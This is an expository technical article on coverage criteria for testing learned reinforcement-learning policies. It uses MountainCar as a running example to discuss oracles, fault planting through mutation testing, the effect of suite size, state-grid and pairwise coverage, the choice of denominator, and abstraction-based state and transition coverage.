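# Coverage criteria for automated testing of learned agent policies

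## What does it mean for testing to cover a policy's behaviour?

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. A program called the agent acts in an environment, usually a simulator, receives a numerical reward after each action, and adjusts over many attempts to collect more reward. Training produces a policy, which is a rule that maps what the agent observes to the action it takes. The policy is typically a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic whose numbers come from training rather than from a programmer. An engineer can learn very little about what the agent will do by reading those numbers.

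People test policies by running them in many generated situations and watching for failures. When failures stop turning up, the policy may be sound, or the tests may have been too similar to expose its faults. Coverage criteria are meant to help distinguish these two cases. Each criterion defines a set of items for tests to exercise and counts how many they have exercised. Programmers have used such counts on ordinary code for decades. Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, trace the first version for neural networks to 2017, and versions for reinforcement learning have followed.

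### A car in a valley

MountainCar is a small problem that researchers use again and again to try out methods. The rules here come from Farama Foundation's *Mountain Car*, part of the documentation for Gymnasium, a widely used collection of practice environments. A car sits in a valley and has to reach a flag on the right-hand hill. Two numbers describe its situation: a position between −1.2 and 0.6, and a velocity between −0.07 and 0.07. At each time step the policy pushes left, pushes right or coasts, and the simulator updates the two numbers:

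new velocity = velocity + 0.001 × push − 0.0025 × cos(3 × position)

new position = position + new velocity

Here push is −1 for left, 0 for coasting and 1 for right. The car starts at rest, at a random position between −0.6 and −0.4. The run ends when the car reaches 0.5 or after 200 steps. The engine is too weak to drive straight up the right hill, because a push adds 0.001 to the velocity while gravity takes away as much as 0.0025 on the steepest part of the climb. The car has to back up the left hill first to build up speed.

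A problem in this form is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule that gives the next state, a reward (here −1 for every step, so quicker is better) and a set of start states. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The transition rule may involve chance. The agent may also see less than the full state, and *Gimitest* (Gross, Mazouni and colleagues, 2026) handles this case with a separate function from states to observations. An episode is one run of the policy from a start state to an end, and its trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in that run.

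A test case is a start state or environment configuration from which a tester runs the policy and judges the result. *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (Betten, Mazouni and colleagues, 2025) writes it as a pair, x = (s₀, key), where s₀ is the start state and the key fixes every random draw the simulator makes. A policy that makes no random choices of its own therefore follows the same trajectory each time it runs on the same x. The tester judges the result with an oracle, a rule that decides whether an episode counts as a failure. In the paper's notation, the oracle takes the trajectory and returns 0 for a pass and 1 for a fail.

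Whether a run counts as a failure depends on the choice of oracle. In the standard MountainCar, a car that hits the left wall stops and the episode continues. Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2022), in *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, treat crossing the left border as unsafe and end the episode there. A run that hits the wall but would still reach the flag at step 150 passes under the standard rule and fails under theirs. The reward can't serve as the oracle either. In an example from the same paper, a driverless car that ignores stop signs arrives sooner and may well earn a higher reward as a result.

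A failure is an episode that the oracle rejects, and a fault is the flaw in the policy that causes it. Suppose a MountainCar policy pushes the wrong way in one narrow band of positions and velocities on the left slope. Any episode that enters that band may run out of time, so a tester could record fifty failures caused by one fault. Papers do not always distinguish the two. Zolfagharian and colleagues define a fault as a problem in the policy but count failing episodes. Their MountainCar result, an average of 466 "faults" against 390 for random testing on the same budget, therefore doesn't show how many separate flaws caused those episodes.

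A failed test does not always reveal a fault in the policy. If a tester triples gravity in MountainCar, the cap on velocity leaves the car too slow to climb out of the valley from a standard start, whatever the policy does (this follows from the formulas above). Betten and colleagues observe that an unsolvable test case gives no information about the quality of the policy.

### Where the idea of coverage comes from

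Statement coverage, the simplest coverage measure for ordinary software, is the number of statements the tests execute divided by the number of statements in the program. If the tests run 40 of a program's 50 statements, coverage is 80%. Tests cannot reveal a fault in code they never run, so the other ten statements could contain undetected faults.

Tests can execute faulty code without exposing the fault. *Coverage and Its Discontents* (Groce, Alipour and Gopinath, 2014) discusses two famous security bugs that illustrate when coverage helps and when it doesn't. In Apple's "goto fail" bug, a duplicated line made the program skip its check of a website's certificate. No test could have executed the skipped check, so a coverage report would have marked it as uncovered, though the essay concedes that a busy developer might not have acted on the report. In Heartbleed, a bug in the OpenSSL encryption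 library, the faulty line copied as many bytes as a stranger on the network requested. Tests could run that line and all the code around it repeatedly without exposing the bug, because only a request with a false length would do so.

Stricter criteria include branch coverage, which counts the jumps between pieces of code as well as the pieces, and path coverage, which counts whole routes through the program. The number of routes may be infinite, since a loop can repeat any number of times. In the 1970s some researchers hoped to find a criterion for which passing the tests would prove the program correct. Zhu, Hall and May (1997) recount in *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy* that others soon showed no computable criterion could do this, and researchers then settled for workable approximations.

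Underneath, all these criteria have the same three parts: a list of items, a rule for when a test exercises an item, and a denominator. The textbook slides of Pezzè and Young (2007) call the items test obligations, and Gligoric, Groce and colleagues, in *Guidelines for Coverage-Based Comparisons of Non-Adequate Test Suites*, call them test requirements. The full set of items that a criterion could count is its coverage domain, D, and the figure is then

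coverage = (items in D that at least one test has exercised) ÷ (all items in D)

This formula does not depend on whether the tests passed. Pezzè and Young require every test to succeed before a suite satisfies a criterion, but Zhu and colleagues measure coverage separately from test results. This separation is more useful for policies, since a tester looking for failures hopes that some tests will fail.

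The denominator is hard to determine because programs often contain dead code, statements that no input can reach. Ideally, a tester would leave these statements out of D, but no general procedure can decide whether a given statement is dead. A suite stuck at 94% coverage may therefore be weak, or it may have covered every reachable statement.

The same thing happens in MountainCar with a toy criterion whose items are the three actions. An episode exercises an action if the policy takes it at least once. A policy that uses all three actions will probably reach 100% coverage within an episode or two, but one that never coasts will stay at two-thirds however long testing continues, even though there may be nothing wrong with it.

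### What people use the number for

Groce and colleagues suspect that much of the disagreement over coverage comes from uncertainty about what measuring it should achieve. Coverage measurements have four uses in policy testing, each with different requirements.

The oldest use of coverage is deciding when to stop testing. The team picks a threshold and generates tests until coverage reaches it. Coverage is attractive for this because it is available even when every test passes, which is when the team most needs to know whether to continue. A stopping criterion has to rise slowly enough that the threshold is worth waiting for, and the toy action criterion rises too quickly.

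Coverage can also guide test generation. Guo and colleagues describe the usual loop of coverage-guided testing, which alters some starting inputs, runs the altered versions, keeps those that raise coverage, and repeats until coverage reaches its target or the computing budget runs out. For a policy, the inputs are start states or environment settings. The loop needs only a signal that something new has happened, so it can work without a known total, and several of the criteria that Guo and colleagues catalogue give a running count rather than a percentage.

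A third use of coverage is choosing tests from an existing pool. Running a policy in a detailed simulator takes a lot of computing time, so a team with 100,000 candidate tests may want only the best 500. Betten and colleagues run several different policies on each candidate and group the candidates into cells by how those policies behaved. To rule out unsolvable tests, they consider only those that at least one policy passes, and from each cell they keep the one that the most policies fail. Coverage can be used in much the same way to compare two finished test suites.

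Coverage is also used for assurance, to show a manager, a regulator or the public that the testing was thorough. The clearest precedent is in aviation. For the most critical airborne software, where a failure could be catastrophic, the US Federal Aviation Administration expects the tests to satisfy MC/DC, a strict criterion on the logical conditions in the code. Assurance is by far the most demanding use of coverage, because these audiences want to know about failures in service, which a coverage figure does not measure. Zhu and colleagues saw coverage as one contribution to confidence in a reliability estimate, and wrote that the exact relationship between a criterion and the reliability of software that passes it remained unclear.

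A coverage criterion that suits one purpose can be poorly suited to another. For example, a search that rewards new and unusual situations may be an excellent way to find failures, but the same reward makes its tests a poor sample of ordinary use. An assurance claim needs some link to the operational distribution, the frequencies with which situations occur where the policy will be used. Even for ordinary code, the evidence on how well coverage tracks fault discovery is mixed.

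### What changes when the program is a policy

Statement coverage is nearly useless for testing a policy. A typical network runs the same lines of code at every step, whatever the observation, so the first step of the first episode already covers most of the code.

In ordinary software, a programmer writes branches to meet a specification, so a tester can find a line such as "if fuel is low, turn back" and write a test for it. A learned policy may also turn back when fuel is low, but no line in it corresponds to that decision. *Assessing and Accelerating Coverage in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that model-free reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns without building an explicit model of its environment, also has no functional requirements to test exhaustively against. The tester therefore has to invent the list of items to cover.

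The tester also loses control of most of the inputs. In MountainCar, the tester picks the start, and the policy's actions then determine every later state. Standard starts cover a ninth of the position range, all at zero velocity. From any of them, a policy that only pushes right never gets the car past position 0, so no number of standard tests will show what it would do on the upper part of the right-hand hill. The tester can place the car there directly in the simulator, but it is then unclear whether those states belong in the coverage denominator, since this policy would never reach them from a standard start.

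Outcomes depend on whole sequences of steps, too. A car at position −0.3, moving right at 0.03, may still reach the flag with 150 steps left, but with five left it is certain to fail, because the flag is at least a dozen steps away even at top speed. The number of steps left is not one of the two state variables, so a tool that records only which states the car visits will treat both cases as the same. A bad push can also show no harm until time runs out a hundred steps later.

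Randomness also limits what a single test can cover. In MountainCar, only the car's starting position is random, but many environments are random throughout, so a policy can pass on one run and fail on the next from the same start. Fixing the random key, as Betten and colleagues do, makes a test repeatable, but each test then shows only one possible sequence of random events.

Ideally, testing would cover a policy's behaviour repertoire, which is all the distinguishable behaviours it can produce over the permitted starts, environments and instructions. For one MountainCar policy, that might include quick climbs after a single swing, slower ones after two or three, runs that hit the left wall, and runs that never reach the goal. For an agent that takes instructions, it includes what the agent does under each of them. Nobody can list the repertoire in advance. Three actions over 200 steps allow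 about 10⁹⁵ different action sequences, and although a deterministic policy will produce only a tiny fraction of them, the tester doesn't know which ones before testing. The tester also has to decide which behaviours count as distinguishable, because two climbs that differ by one step can be the same behaviour or different ones depending on what the tester measures.

Every practical criterion therefore counts something more manageable in place of the repertoire, and most proposals fall into three families. State coverage divides the state space into regions, such as small boxes of position and velocity in MountainCar, and measures the share of them that test episodes have visited. Neuron coverage measures the share of the network's neurons, or of ranges of their activity, that tests have triggered. Coverage of behaviour descriptors summarises each trajectory in a few numbers, such as the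 leftmost point the car reached and the steps it took, and counts the distinct combinations observed.

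## How can one tell whether a coverage criterion is any good?

Researchers who propose a coverage criterion usually claim that it helps find faults. This claim can mean three different things, and each needs its own experiment.

A coverage criterion is good in one sense if test suites with higher coverage detect more faults. To check this, a researcher takes a policy with known faults, builds many test suites for it, and sees whether the suites with higher coverage detect more of the faults. A team that uses coverage to choose between two finished suites assumes this is true.

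It can also mean that a search guided by coverage finds more faults than a random search given the same computing time. A criterion that does well on finished suites can still do badly on this comparison. For example, it might track fault detection closely but take so long to compute that a random search could run twice as many tests in the same time.

The most ambitious claim for a coverage criterion is that test suites with full coverage miss few faults. Groce and colleagues distinguish five questions that people have about a test suite, and the first is whether they can stop testing. To answer it, a researcher needs suites that reach full coverage and a count of the known faults they miss. A strong correlation between coverage and the number of faults detected isn't enough. If a policy has 20 faults and the number detected rises linearly from zero at no coverage to eight at full coverage,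 the correlation is perfect, but suites with full coverage still miss 12 faults.

### The effect of suite size

Adding a test to a suite can't lower the suite's coverage or the number of faults it detects. Large suites therefore tend to have high coverage and detect many faults, whether or not coverage has anything to do with finding faults. The invented figures below show how misleading this correlation can be. A researcher has built nine suites for a MountainCar policy with ten known faults, three suites at each of three sizes.

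| Tests in each suite | Coverage of the three suites | Faults each suite found |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20%, 25%, 30% | 2, 1, 2 |
| 50 | 45%, 50%, 55% | 5, 4, 5 |
| 200 | 70%, 75%, 80% | 8, 7, 8 |

Across all nine suites, the correlation between coverage and faults found is 0.96, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. Among suites of the same size it is exactly zero, so the apparent benefit of higher coverage came entirely from running more tests. In each row, the suite with the highest coverage finds no more faults than the one with the lowest.

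Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, looked for this effect in five large Java programs, the largest with 724,000 lines of code. They drew tests at random from each program's suite to make 31,000 smaller suites, 1,000 at each size (3 tests, 10, 30, 100 and so on). For faults they used mutants, which are copies of the program with one small deliberate change, such as a reversed condition. A suite "kills" a mutant if at least one test in the suite fails on that mutant. They used Kendall's τ to compare the ranking of the suites by coverage with their ranking by mutants killed. It is 1 if the rankings match and about 0 if they are unrelated.

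Across suites of all sizes, the correlation (τ) between coverage and the share of mutants killed was between 0.79 and 0.95 in all five programs. Among suites of equal size, the correlation was always lower, but by very different amounts. For Apache POI, a library for handling Microsoft documents, it fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85, which is still useful. For Joda Time, a library for dates and times, it fell from at least 0.80 to roughly zero.

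They also tried a measure of depth, dividing the number of mutants a suite killed by the number in the code it ran. Among suites of equal size, this measure generally had only a low correlation with coverage. Stricter types of coverage didn't help much either, because all three types they measured ranked the suites in nearly the same order. Anyone who proposes an elaborate criterion for policies should therefore check whether a simple one gives the same ranking with less work.

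Gopinath and colleagues presented a more favourable result at the same conference in *Code coverage for suite evaluation by developers* (2014). They compared suites across many Java projects, since a developer usually has one suite to judge rather than many to rank. Statement coverage was the best predictor of mutants killed, and adding suite size to their statistical model didn't improve it. Inozemtseva and Holmes were unsure how to interpret this, because size and coverage are so strongly correlated that adding one to a model that already contains the other may make little difference.

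Gopinath and Holmes later joined six other researchers to address the contradiction in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set* (Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, 2020). They object to treating suite size as a nuisance to be held constant in experiments. Developers don't set out to write 100 tests, but they may write tests to cover untested code, and the suite grows as a result. If so, comparing only suites of equal size leaves out part of the benefit of aiming for coverage.

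They also point out a statistical trap. Some studies record only whether a suite detected one particular fault, yes or no, and a correlation with a yes-or-no result can't reach 1. If the coverage scores follow a normal distribution, the highest possible value is

r_max = exp(−z²/2) ÷ √(2πp(1 − p))

where p is the share of suites that detect the fault, and z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability p. The ceiling is about 0.80 when half the suites detect the fault and 0.58 when nine in ten do. One bug in their data, from a compiler called Closure, shows how easily this happens. Only 23 of 6,068 tests detect it, yet a random tenth of the tests will include at least one of those 23 about 91% of the time. At that size, even a perfect criterion would show a correlation of 0.56 and look mediocre. This ceiling doesn't apply to the figures from Inozemtseva and Holmes,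 who scored each suite on thousands of mutants at once, but the objection about how suites grow does.

Chen and colleagues took 231 real bugs in Java programs, along with the tests that developers had written. They picked tests at random, kept each one that covered something new, and stopped when nothing was left to cover. As the selection grew, they compared its chance of detecting the bug with that of a random selection of the same size, repeating the procedure 100 times for each bug. On average, the tests picked for coverage were more likely to detect the bug. But when they cut a suite that detected the bug down to a smaller one that still had full coverage, the chance of detecting it dropped substantially.

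Their comparison suits policies well because simulators are slow, so testers often have a fixed budget and must choose which tests to run. The budget should be measured in computing time or simulator steps rather than the number of tests. For ordinary software too, Chen and colleagues recommend directly measuring the computing resources that tests use.

Comparing policy test suites with the same number of episodes can distort the relationship between state coverage and failures, because episodes differ in length. In standard MountainCar, a failing run lasts all 200 steps while a passing run stops at the flag, so failing runs have more steps in which to visit new states, and coverage could rise with failures. If the oracle instead ends the episode when the car reaches the left wall, many failing runs will be short, and coverage could fall as failures rise.

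### Planting faults on purpose

These experiments only work if the researcher knows what the faults are. For ordinary software, developers can supply a list of bugs they have already fixed. A trained policy rarely comes with such a list, so researchers create faulty policies by altering the training process or the finished policy. They then check whether the tests can distinguish the faulty policies from normal ones. This technique, called mutation testing, also produced the Java mutants.

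In *Mutation Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based on Real Faults*, Tambon, Majdinasab and colleagues (2023) defined eleven mutation operators, which are rules for making particular kinds of change. Four disturb what the agent receives from the environment during training, for example by adding noise to the reward. Five imitate mistakes in coding the learning algorithm, such as using the wrong loss function (the formula that training tries to minimise) or failing to record that an episode has ended. The remaining two change the arithmetic inside the network or the procedure that adjusts its numbers. Tambon and colleagues dropped some operators from earlier work by Lu and colleagues because no real fault had motivated them, and others, such as removing a neuron, because they would probably just crash the program.

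It is harder to decide when a test has killed one of these mutants. In ordinary software, a test kills a mutant if it passes on the original and fails on the mutant. Here researchers have to train every mutant, and training is random, so two policies from identical code can perform very differently. Tambon and colleagues used the DQN algorithm to train 20 unaltered policies on CartPole, a task where a cart has to keep a pole upright. The policies earned an average reward of 414, with a standard deviation of 143. A mutant may therefore earn a low reward because of an unlucky training run rather than the mutation.

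They therefore trained 20 policies with each mutation and compared them with 20 normal ones, using three rules. The table gives the results for PPO, another widely used training algorithm, in the standard CartPole environment.

| What the rule compares | When the mutation counts as killed | Killed, out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Average rewards, one mutant against one normal policy (adapted from Lu and colleagues) | The mutant earns less than 90% of the normal reward in at least 80% of pairs | 6 |
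| Rewards of the two groups of 20 | The difference is statistically significant and at least half a standard deviation | 8 |
| How far the mutants' rewards differ from normal, against how far normal policies differ among themselves | The same statistical test finds a clear difference between these distances | 10 |

Every row used the same policies and test environment, so the rule alone accounts for the rise from half the mutations to five-sixths of them. A claim such as "our suite kills 80% of mutants" means little unless the reader knows which rule the researchers used.

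Tambon and colleagues then generated more test environments by changing the masses of the cart and pole, and did something similar for LunarLander, a harder task in which a spacecraft must land between two flags. Several mutations, including the wrong loss function, were so damaging that every environment killed them. Such mutants don't help compare coverage criteria, because any suite will detect them.

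At the other extreme, none of the three rules detected reward noise in the standard version of either task when the policy was trained with PPO. The noise may not have harmed the trained policy, in which case there was no fault to find. Inozemtseva and Holmes had a similar problem with Java mutants that behave exactly like the original program. They assumed that any mutant the full test suite didn't detect was one of these, and so excluded 35% of one program's mutants. This also excluded any real faults that the developers' tests missed.

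More recent work has tried to make the planted faults realistic. *µPRL* (2025) compiles a catalogue of real reinforcement learning faults from software repositories and derives its mutation operators from it. In its experiments, the resulting mutants separated strong test generators from weak ones, which planted faults must at least do if they are to be used to judge tests. *DRLMutation*, by Li, Zheng and colleagues, is another mutation framework for reinforcement learning.

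Even realistic training mistakes may be a poor test of a coverage criterion, because they can damage the policy almost everywhere, whereas a criterion is most valuable for finding faults in rarely visited states. The MountainCar policy with one narrow faulty band might earn nearly the same average reward as a healthy one, and all three rules above depend on reward. A researcher could plant that kind of fault by training the policy normally and then overriding its action inside the band. The fault's location would then be known exactly, but the researcher could easily choose a location that suits the criterion.

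### When many failures come from one fault

Counting failures as if they were separate faults can make a criterion look good for the wrong reason. Among the Java bugs that Chen and colleagues studied, one makes 1,998 tests fail, 42% of all the tests available for it, while another makes only one test fail. Counting failing tests would give the bug that is easy to detect about two thousand times the weight of the hard one.

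A search for policy failures can inflate the failure count without anyone intending it. Once it finds a start state from which the policy fails, the policy will often fail from slightly altered versions of that state too, and the count climbs quickly. If one search reports 300 failures from a single fault and another reports 40 failures from eight faults, the raw count ranks the first search higher even though it found fewer faults. Planted faults avoid this problem as long as each mutant counts once, no matter how many tests fail on it.

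### Tests that no policy could pass

A search can also inflate its count with impossible tests, like the MountainCar with tripled gravity. Multi-Policy Test Case Selection, the method of Betten and colleagues, checks for this by requiring at least one policy to pass. Because their test cases fix every random draw, a single pass proves that the test is solvable. They then score each test x by how many of the m policies fail it:

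difficulty(x) = (number of policies that fail x) ÷ m, if at least one policy passes

difficulty(x) = 0, if none does

With 15 policies, the hardest test the method can accept is one that 14 of them fail.

They tried this on simplified versions of four Atari games. For each game they trained more than 100 policies, used 15 strong ones to select tests, and kept 20 others of similar strength to evaluate the selection. A policy failed a test if its game ended within ten steps. They could confirm that about 40% to 90% of the candidate tests were solvable, depending on the game and the method that generated the tests. At the lower end, more than half the apparent failures may have been unavoidable. A study that compares coverage criteria by counting failures could easily favor whichever criterion leads the search to unsolvable situations.

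The selected tests were also harder for the 20 evaluation policies, which had played no part in choosing them. These policies failed the selected tests 5 to 23 percentage points more often than they failed solvable tests chosen because one particular policy had failed them. On average, about 88% of the evaluation policies failed the tests chosen with a single policy in Space Invaders, but only about 25% did in Breakout. A criterion that finds many failures in one Breakout policy may therefore find far fewer in another, so a convincing experiment has to include several policies.

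Test difficulty alone isn't enough to judge a criterion. When Betten and colleagues kept the 2,500 hardest tests for the game Asterix, the evaluation policies failed 95% of the time, and a single policy accounted for 91% of the passes. This suggests that many of the tests involved much the same problem, which one policy happened to be able to solve. When they kept only the hardest test in each behaviour cell, the passes were spread almost evenly across the policies.

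The check has two weaknesses. A pass only shows that a policy can survive for ten steps, and the game might already be lost by then. More seriously, a test that all 15 policies fail may still be passable. All of the policies came from the same training algorithm and the same script, so they may share a blind spot, and the method would discard tests that expose it along with the impossible ones. Adding policies trained in a different way, or a planning program that searches for a winning sequence of actions, would prevent some of those tests from being discarded.

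## How is coverage of the state space measured?

State coverage is the easiest of the three families to compute because it doesn't require access to the network's internals. A tester needs only a log of the states visited in test episodes and a way to divide the state space into regions. For MountainCar, the tester could divide the position and velocity ranges into 20 equal intervals each. This gives 400 cells, 0.09 wide in position and 0.007 in velocity. An episode covers a cell if the car's position and velocity fall in it at any step.

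### Counting cells on a grid

Shi, Yin and Zheng (2024) turned this idea into a set of criteria in *Multi-granularity coverage criteria for deep reinforcement learning systems*. According to Guo and colleagues' summary, the tester records the lowest and highest value that each state variable took during training, and the box formed by those ranges is the space to cover.

In the table's formulas, a state consists of *n* numbers, each number's range is divided into *k* equal intervals, and *a* is the number of possible actions. Guo and colleagues define the criteria in words, so the formula for boundary coverage is one reasonable interpretation of their definition.

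| Criterion | A test exercises an item when | Items in the domain | MountainCar, k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid (k-multisection) state coverage | the agent enters a cell | kⁿ | 400 |
| State boundary coverage | a variable reaches the lowest or highest value seen in training | 2n | 4 |
| Action coverage | the policy takes an action | a | 3 |
| State-action coverage | the policy takes an action in a cell | kⁿ × a | 1,200 |
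| Pairwise state coverage | two variables fall in a given pair of intervals | k² × n(n − 1)/2 | 400 |

If the action is continuous, such as a steering angle, the tester divides its range into intervals too, and can count the extremes separately. In MountainCar, pairwise coverage is the same as grid coverage because the state has only two variables.

Boundary coverage measures each variable separately, so a test suite can reach every extreme without ever combining two of them, such as the highest speed and the sharpest turn.

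Many policies can cover only a small fraction of state-action pairs. A deterministic policy takes one action in each exact state, so it can take more than one action within a cell only if a decision boundary crosses that cell. Suppose a policy can reach 130 cells, and it takes two actions in 20 of them and one in each of the rest. It can then cover at most 150 of the 1,200 pairs, or 12.5%.

*Assessing behaviour coverage in a multi-agent system simulation for autonomous vehicle testing* (2025) compared several kinds of simulated agent that share the road with a vehicle under test. Random agents had by far the highest action coverage. Agents that planned ahead or were trained with reinforcement learning used a wider range of actions than agents that only reacted to things nearby. Action coverage therefore measures variety, and a high figure may only mean that the agent behaves erratically.

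### The choice of denominator

Suppose a test suite for one MountainCar policy visits 120 of the 400 cells. The car can't reach some of the other 280. It can't be well past the flag and moving left, because the episode ends when it reaches the flag. It also can't be close to the left wall and moving right at top speed, because it must have stopped at the wall or turned round just before it, and one cell isn't enough room to reach even half of top speed.

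Say that some sequence of pushes from a standard start can reach 240 cells, and that this particular policy can reach 130. (All these counts are invented.) The same tests then have three different coverage figures:

| Denominator | Cells | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Every cell on the grid | 400 | 30% |
| Cells that are physically reachable | 240 | 50% |
| Cells that this policy can reach | 130 | 92% |

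A team with an 80% threshold would stop testing under the last of these definitions. Under the other two, it would never reach the threshold, because this policy can reach at most 130 cells, which is 32.5% of the grid and 54% of the physically reachable cells.

The 92% figure is the most relevant for finding faults in this policy from standard starts, because few of the cells it visits remain untested. But if a gust of wind or a faulty sensor takes the car off its usual path, it could end up in any of the other 110 reachable cells, and the 50% figure is more informative about that risk. A retrained policy may reach a different set of cells, so the team must recalculate the 130 after retraining, while the 240 stays the same as long as the physics and the permitted starts do.

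The choice of denominator hardly matters when comparing two suites on the same policy. A suite that visits 120 cells has higher coverage than one that visits 100 under any of the three denominators, provided they count the same cells.

The more informative denominators are harder to obtain. To find the physically reachable cells in MountainCar, a program could start from the cells that contain a permitted start, add every cell that a single push can lead to, and repeat until it finds no more. This tends to overestimate the number of reachable cells, because the program treats the car as if it could be anywhere inside a cell and so can combine moves that the car could not make in sequence. Trying many action sequences in the simulator tends to underestimate it, because some cells are hard to get to. MountainCar has only two state variables, so a tester can use both methods and see how far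 apart the results are. A detailed driving simulator has far too many variables for the first method.

It is hard to identify which cells of the state space a policy can reach, because the only general way to find them is to run the policy. If the tester counts only the cells in the test suite's own log as reachable, the suite scores 100% regardless of what it missed. The list of reachable cells should come from a separate and much larger set of runs, and even then it may be incomplete.

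Shi and colleagues' use of training ranges is a compromise that takes little effort, but the box still contains impossible combinations of position and velocity. The box also depends on how widely the agent explored. If the car never went faster than 0.05 in either direction during training, the box leaves out more than a quarter of the legal velocity range. A test that reaches a speed of 0.06 then adds nothing to grid coverage, even though one might expect a learned policy to be least reliable in unfamiliar states. Boundary coverage does count such a test, but only as reaching one more end of a range.

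Some researchers report a count instead of a fraction of the state space. Betten and colleagues counted the unique observations per test case in their suites for simplified Atari games. In Space Invaders, the suite that kept the hardest test from each behaviour cell produced 30.7 unique observations per test, against 2.3 for a suite of the 2,500 hardest tests overall. The gain was about 50% in Asterix and Seaquest, but in Breakout the 2,500 hardest tests produced slightly more. These counts can be used to compare how varied two suites are within a game, but not to measure how much of the game either suite left unvisited.

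*AgentAssay* (2026) tries to get a percentage without knowing the total. It deals with software agents that use tools and converse in natural language, whose possible states are endless. The tester first groups similar states into abstract ones and then computes

coverage = 1 − e^(−N/λ)

where N is the number of distinct abstract states observed and λ is the number the tester expects for that class of agent. With λ = 100, the first 50 states bring coverage to 39%, and the next 50 add only another 24 points. Finding exactly as many states as expected therefore gives 63%. If the tester had expected 50 states instead, the same 100 would score 86%. The formula is useful for seeing when new states are becoming rare, but it isn't a share of anything, and a reader who sees "86% state coverage" could easily take it for one.

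### What happens as the number of variables grows

The width of the intervals affects measured coverage even in two dimensions. Suppose the tester halves every interval in the MountainCar example, which splits each cell into four. The suite that visited 120 of 400 cells now visits between 120 and 480 of 1,600, so coverage is between 7.5% and 30%, depending on how much of each old cell the car explored. Halving the intervals can never raise coverage. With a coarse grid, however, tests can miss a fault in a small corner of a cell that already counts as covered.

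Adding variables has a much larger effect. Suppose a policy observes 15 numbers and the tester divides each into ten intervals, which gives 10¹⁵ cells. Counting only the start states, 444,764 tests can fill at most about 4.4 cells in every ten billion. Counting every state in 200-step episodes raises the limit to about nine in a hundred million. An ordinary report would show 0% coverage for both a varied suite and a repetitive one, and no practical amount of extra testing would change that.

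Pairwise coverage reduces the number of items to cover by considering two variables at a time. Fifteen variables form 105 pairs, and each pair has 10 × 10 combinations of intervals, which gives 10,500 items. Each state covers 105 of them, one for each pair. If a tester could draw states uniformly at random, about a thousand states would leave less than one item uncovered on average.

States from real episodes are much less evenly spread, because variables such as speed and distance travelled tend to change together. Pairwise coverage will rise more slowly for these states, and it may stay below 100% because physics rules out some combinations. But where the tester can set all the variables freely, pairwise coverage soon reaches its maximum. The remaining 443,000 or so tests in the example would add almost nothing to it, however useful they were.

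Pairwise coverage also gives up any assurance about three or more conditions occurring together. Take a driving policy and three settings with two values each:

| Test | Road | Light | Pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dry | Day | No |
| 2 | Dry | Night | Yes |
| 3 | Wet | Day | Yes |
| 4 | Wet | Night | No |

These four tests include every possible pair of values, so pairwise coverage is 100%. None of them has a pedestrian on a wet road at night, so a policy that fails only in that combination passes all four.

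The criterion from Shi and colleagues allows higher-order combinations, so the tester can move up to triples. With 15 variables and ten intervals, there are 455 triples and 455,000 items, roughly one for each test in the example. Groups of four give 13.65 million items. The best group size depends on how many conditions usually have to coincide before the policy fails, which nobody knows before testing.

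Some test generators score how unfamiliar a state is instead of dividing the state space into a grid. MDPFuzz, re-examined in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)* (2024), uses probability densities. *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses the prediction error of a small neural network. These scores help guide a search, but no value naturally corresponds to 100% coverage.

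### Compressing the state before counting

Another way to deal with many variables is to squeeze the states into a few dimensions and put the grid there. Approximate Pseudo-Coverage, from *Assessing and Accelerating Coverage in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, does this in four steps:

1. The tester runs the policy and records the states it visits.
2. An algorithm called t-SNE places each state as a point on a flat map, trying to keep states that were close neighbours near each other.
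3. The tester lays a grid over the map.
4. Coverage is the number of grid cells that contain a point, divided by the number of cells.

The experiments used CartPole, which has four state variables, and highway-env, a simulator of driving on a motorway.

When t-SNE projects states onto a two-dimensional map, a grid on that map has a manageable number of cells however many variables the state has. But an empty cell may not correspond to any state. Standard t-SNE also computes the whole map from the points it is given, so if the tester adds new states and reruns it, the old ones can move, and the share of occupied cells can change for reasons unrelated to the new tests. Two test suites are therefore comparable only if the tester maps them together. Even then, the gaps between distant groups of points mean little, and so does the number of empty cells in those gaps.

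At each step, a recurrent neural network takes in a new input and a list of numbers, called its hidden state, carried over from the previous step. *DeepCruiser* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2018) treats these hidden states as the space to cover. It runs training data through the trained network and records the sequence of hidden states for each input, then uses principal component analysis to find the few directions along which the hidden states vary most. Unlike a t-SNE map, these directions stay fixed once computed, so the tester can place new states on the same axes. Dividing each direction into equal intervals gives a grid, and each cell of the grid is an abstract state.

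Du and colleagues also record transitions between cells. An abstract transition from cell A to cell B exists if the network went from some state in A to some state in B in a single step. They count how often each transition occurs under different inputs to build a simplified Markov decision process that describes how the network tends to move between cells.

DeepStellar, a 2019 system that Guo and colleagues describe, has a similar construction and takes the denominators from training:

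basic state coverage = (abstract states visited in both training and testing) ÷ (abstract states visited in training)

basic transition coverage = (abstract transitions made in both training and testing) ÷ (abstract transitions made in training)

A separate boundary criterion covers cells that training never visited. Du and colleagues measure such a cell's distance from the visited region by adding up the grid steps along each axis.

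Transition coverage can distinguish test suites that have nearly equal state coverage. In one of Du and colleagues' illustrations, three recorded sequences pass through four abstract states and make six different abstract transitions. A test that goes from the first state to the second and then the third covers three-quarters of the states but only a third of the transitions. It would cover an eighth if the total included all 16 ordered pairs of states.

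The same count works on the MountainCar grid, where the percentage covered again depends heavily on the denominator. The grid has 160,000 ordered pairs of cells. But in one step the car moves less than the width of a cell, and its velocity changes by at most half the height of one, so unless it hits the wall it can only stay in its cell or enter one of the eight surrounding cells. That leaves at most 3,600 transitions. A suite that makes 500 of them covers 0.3% of the ordered pairs, or about 14% of the 3,600 transitions.

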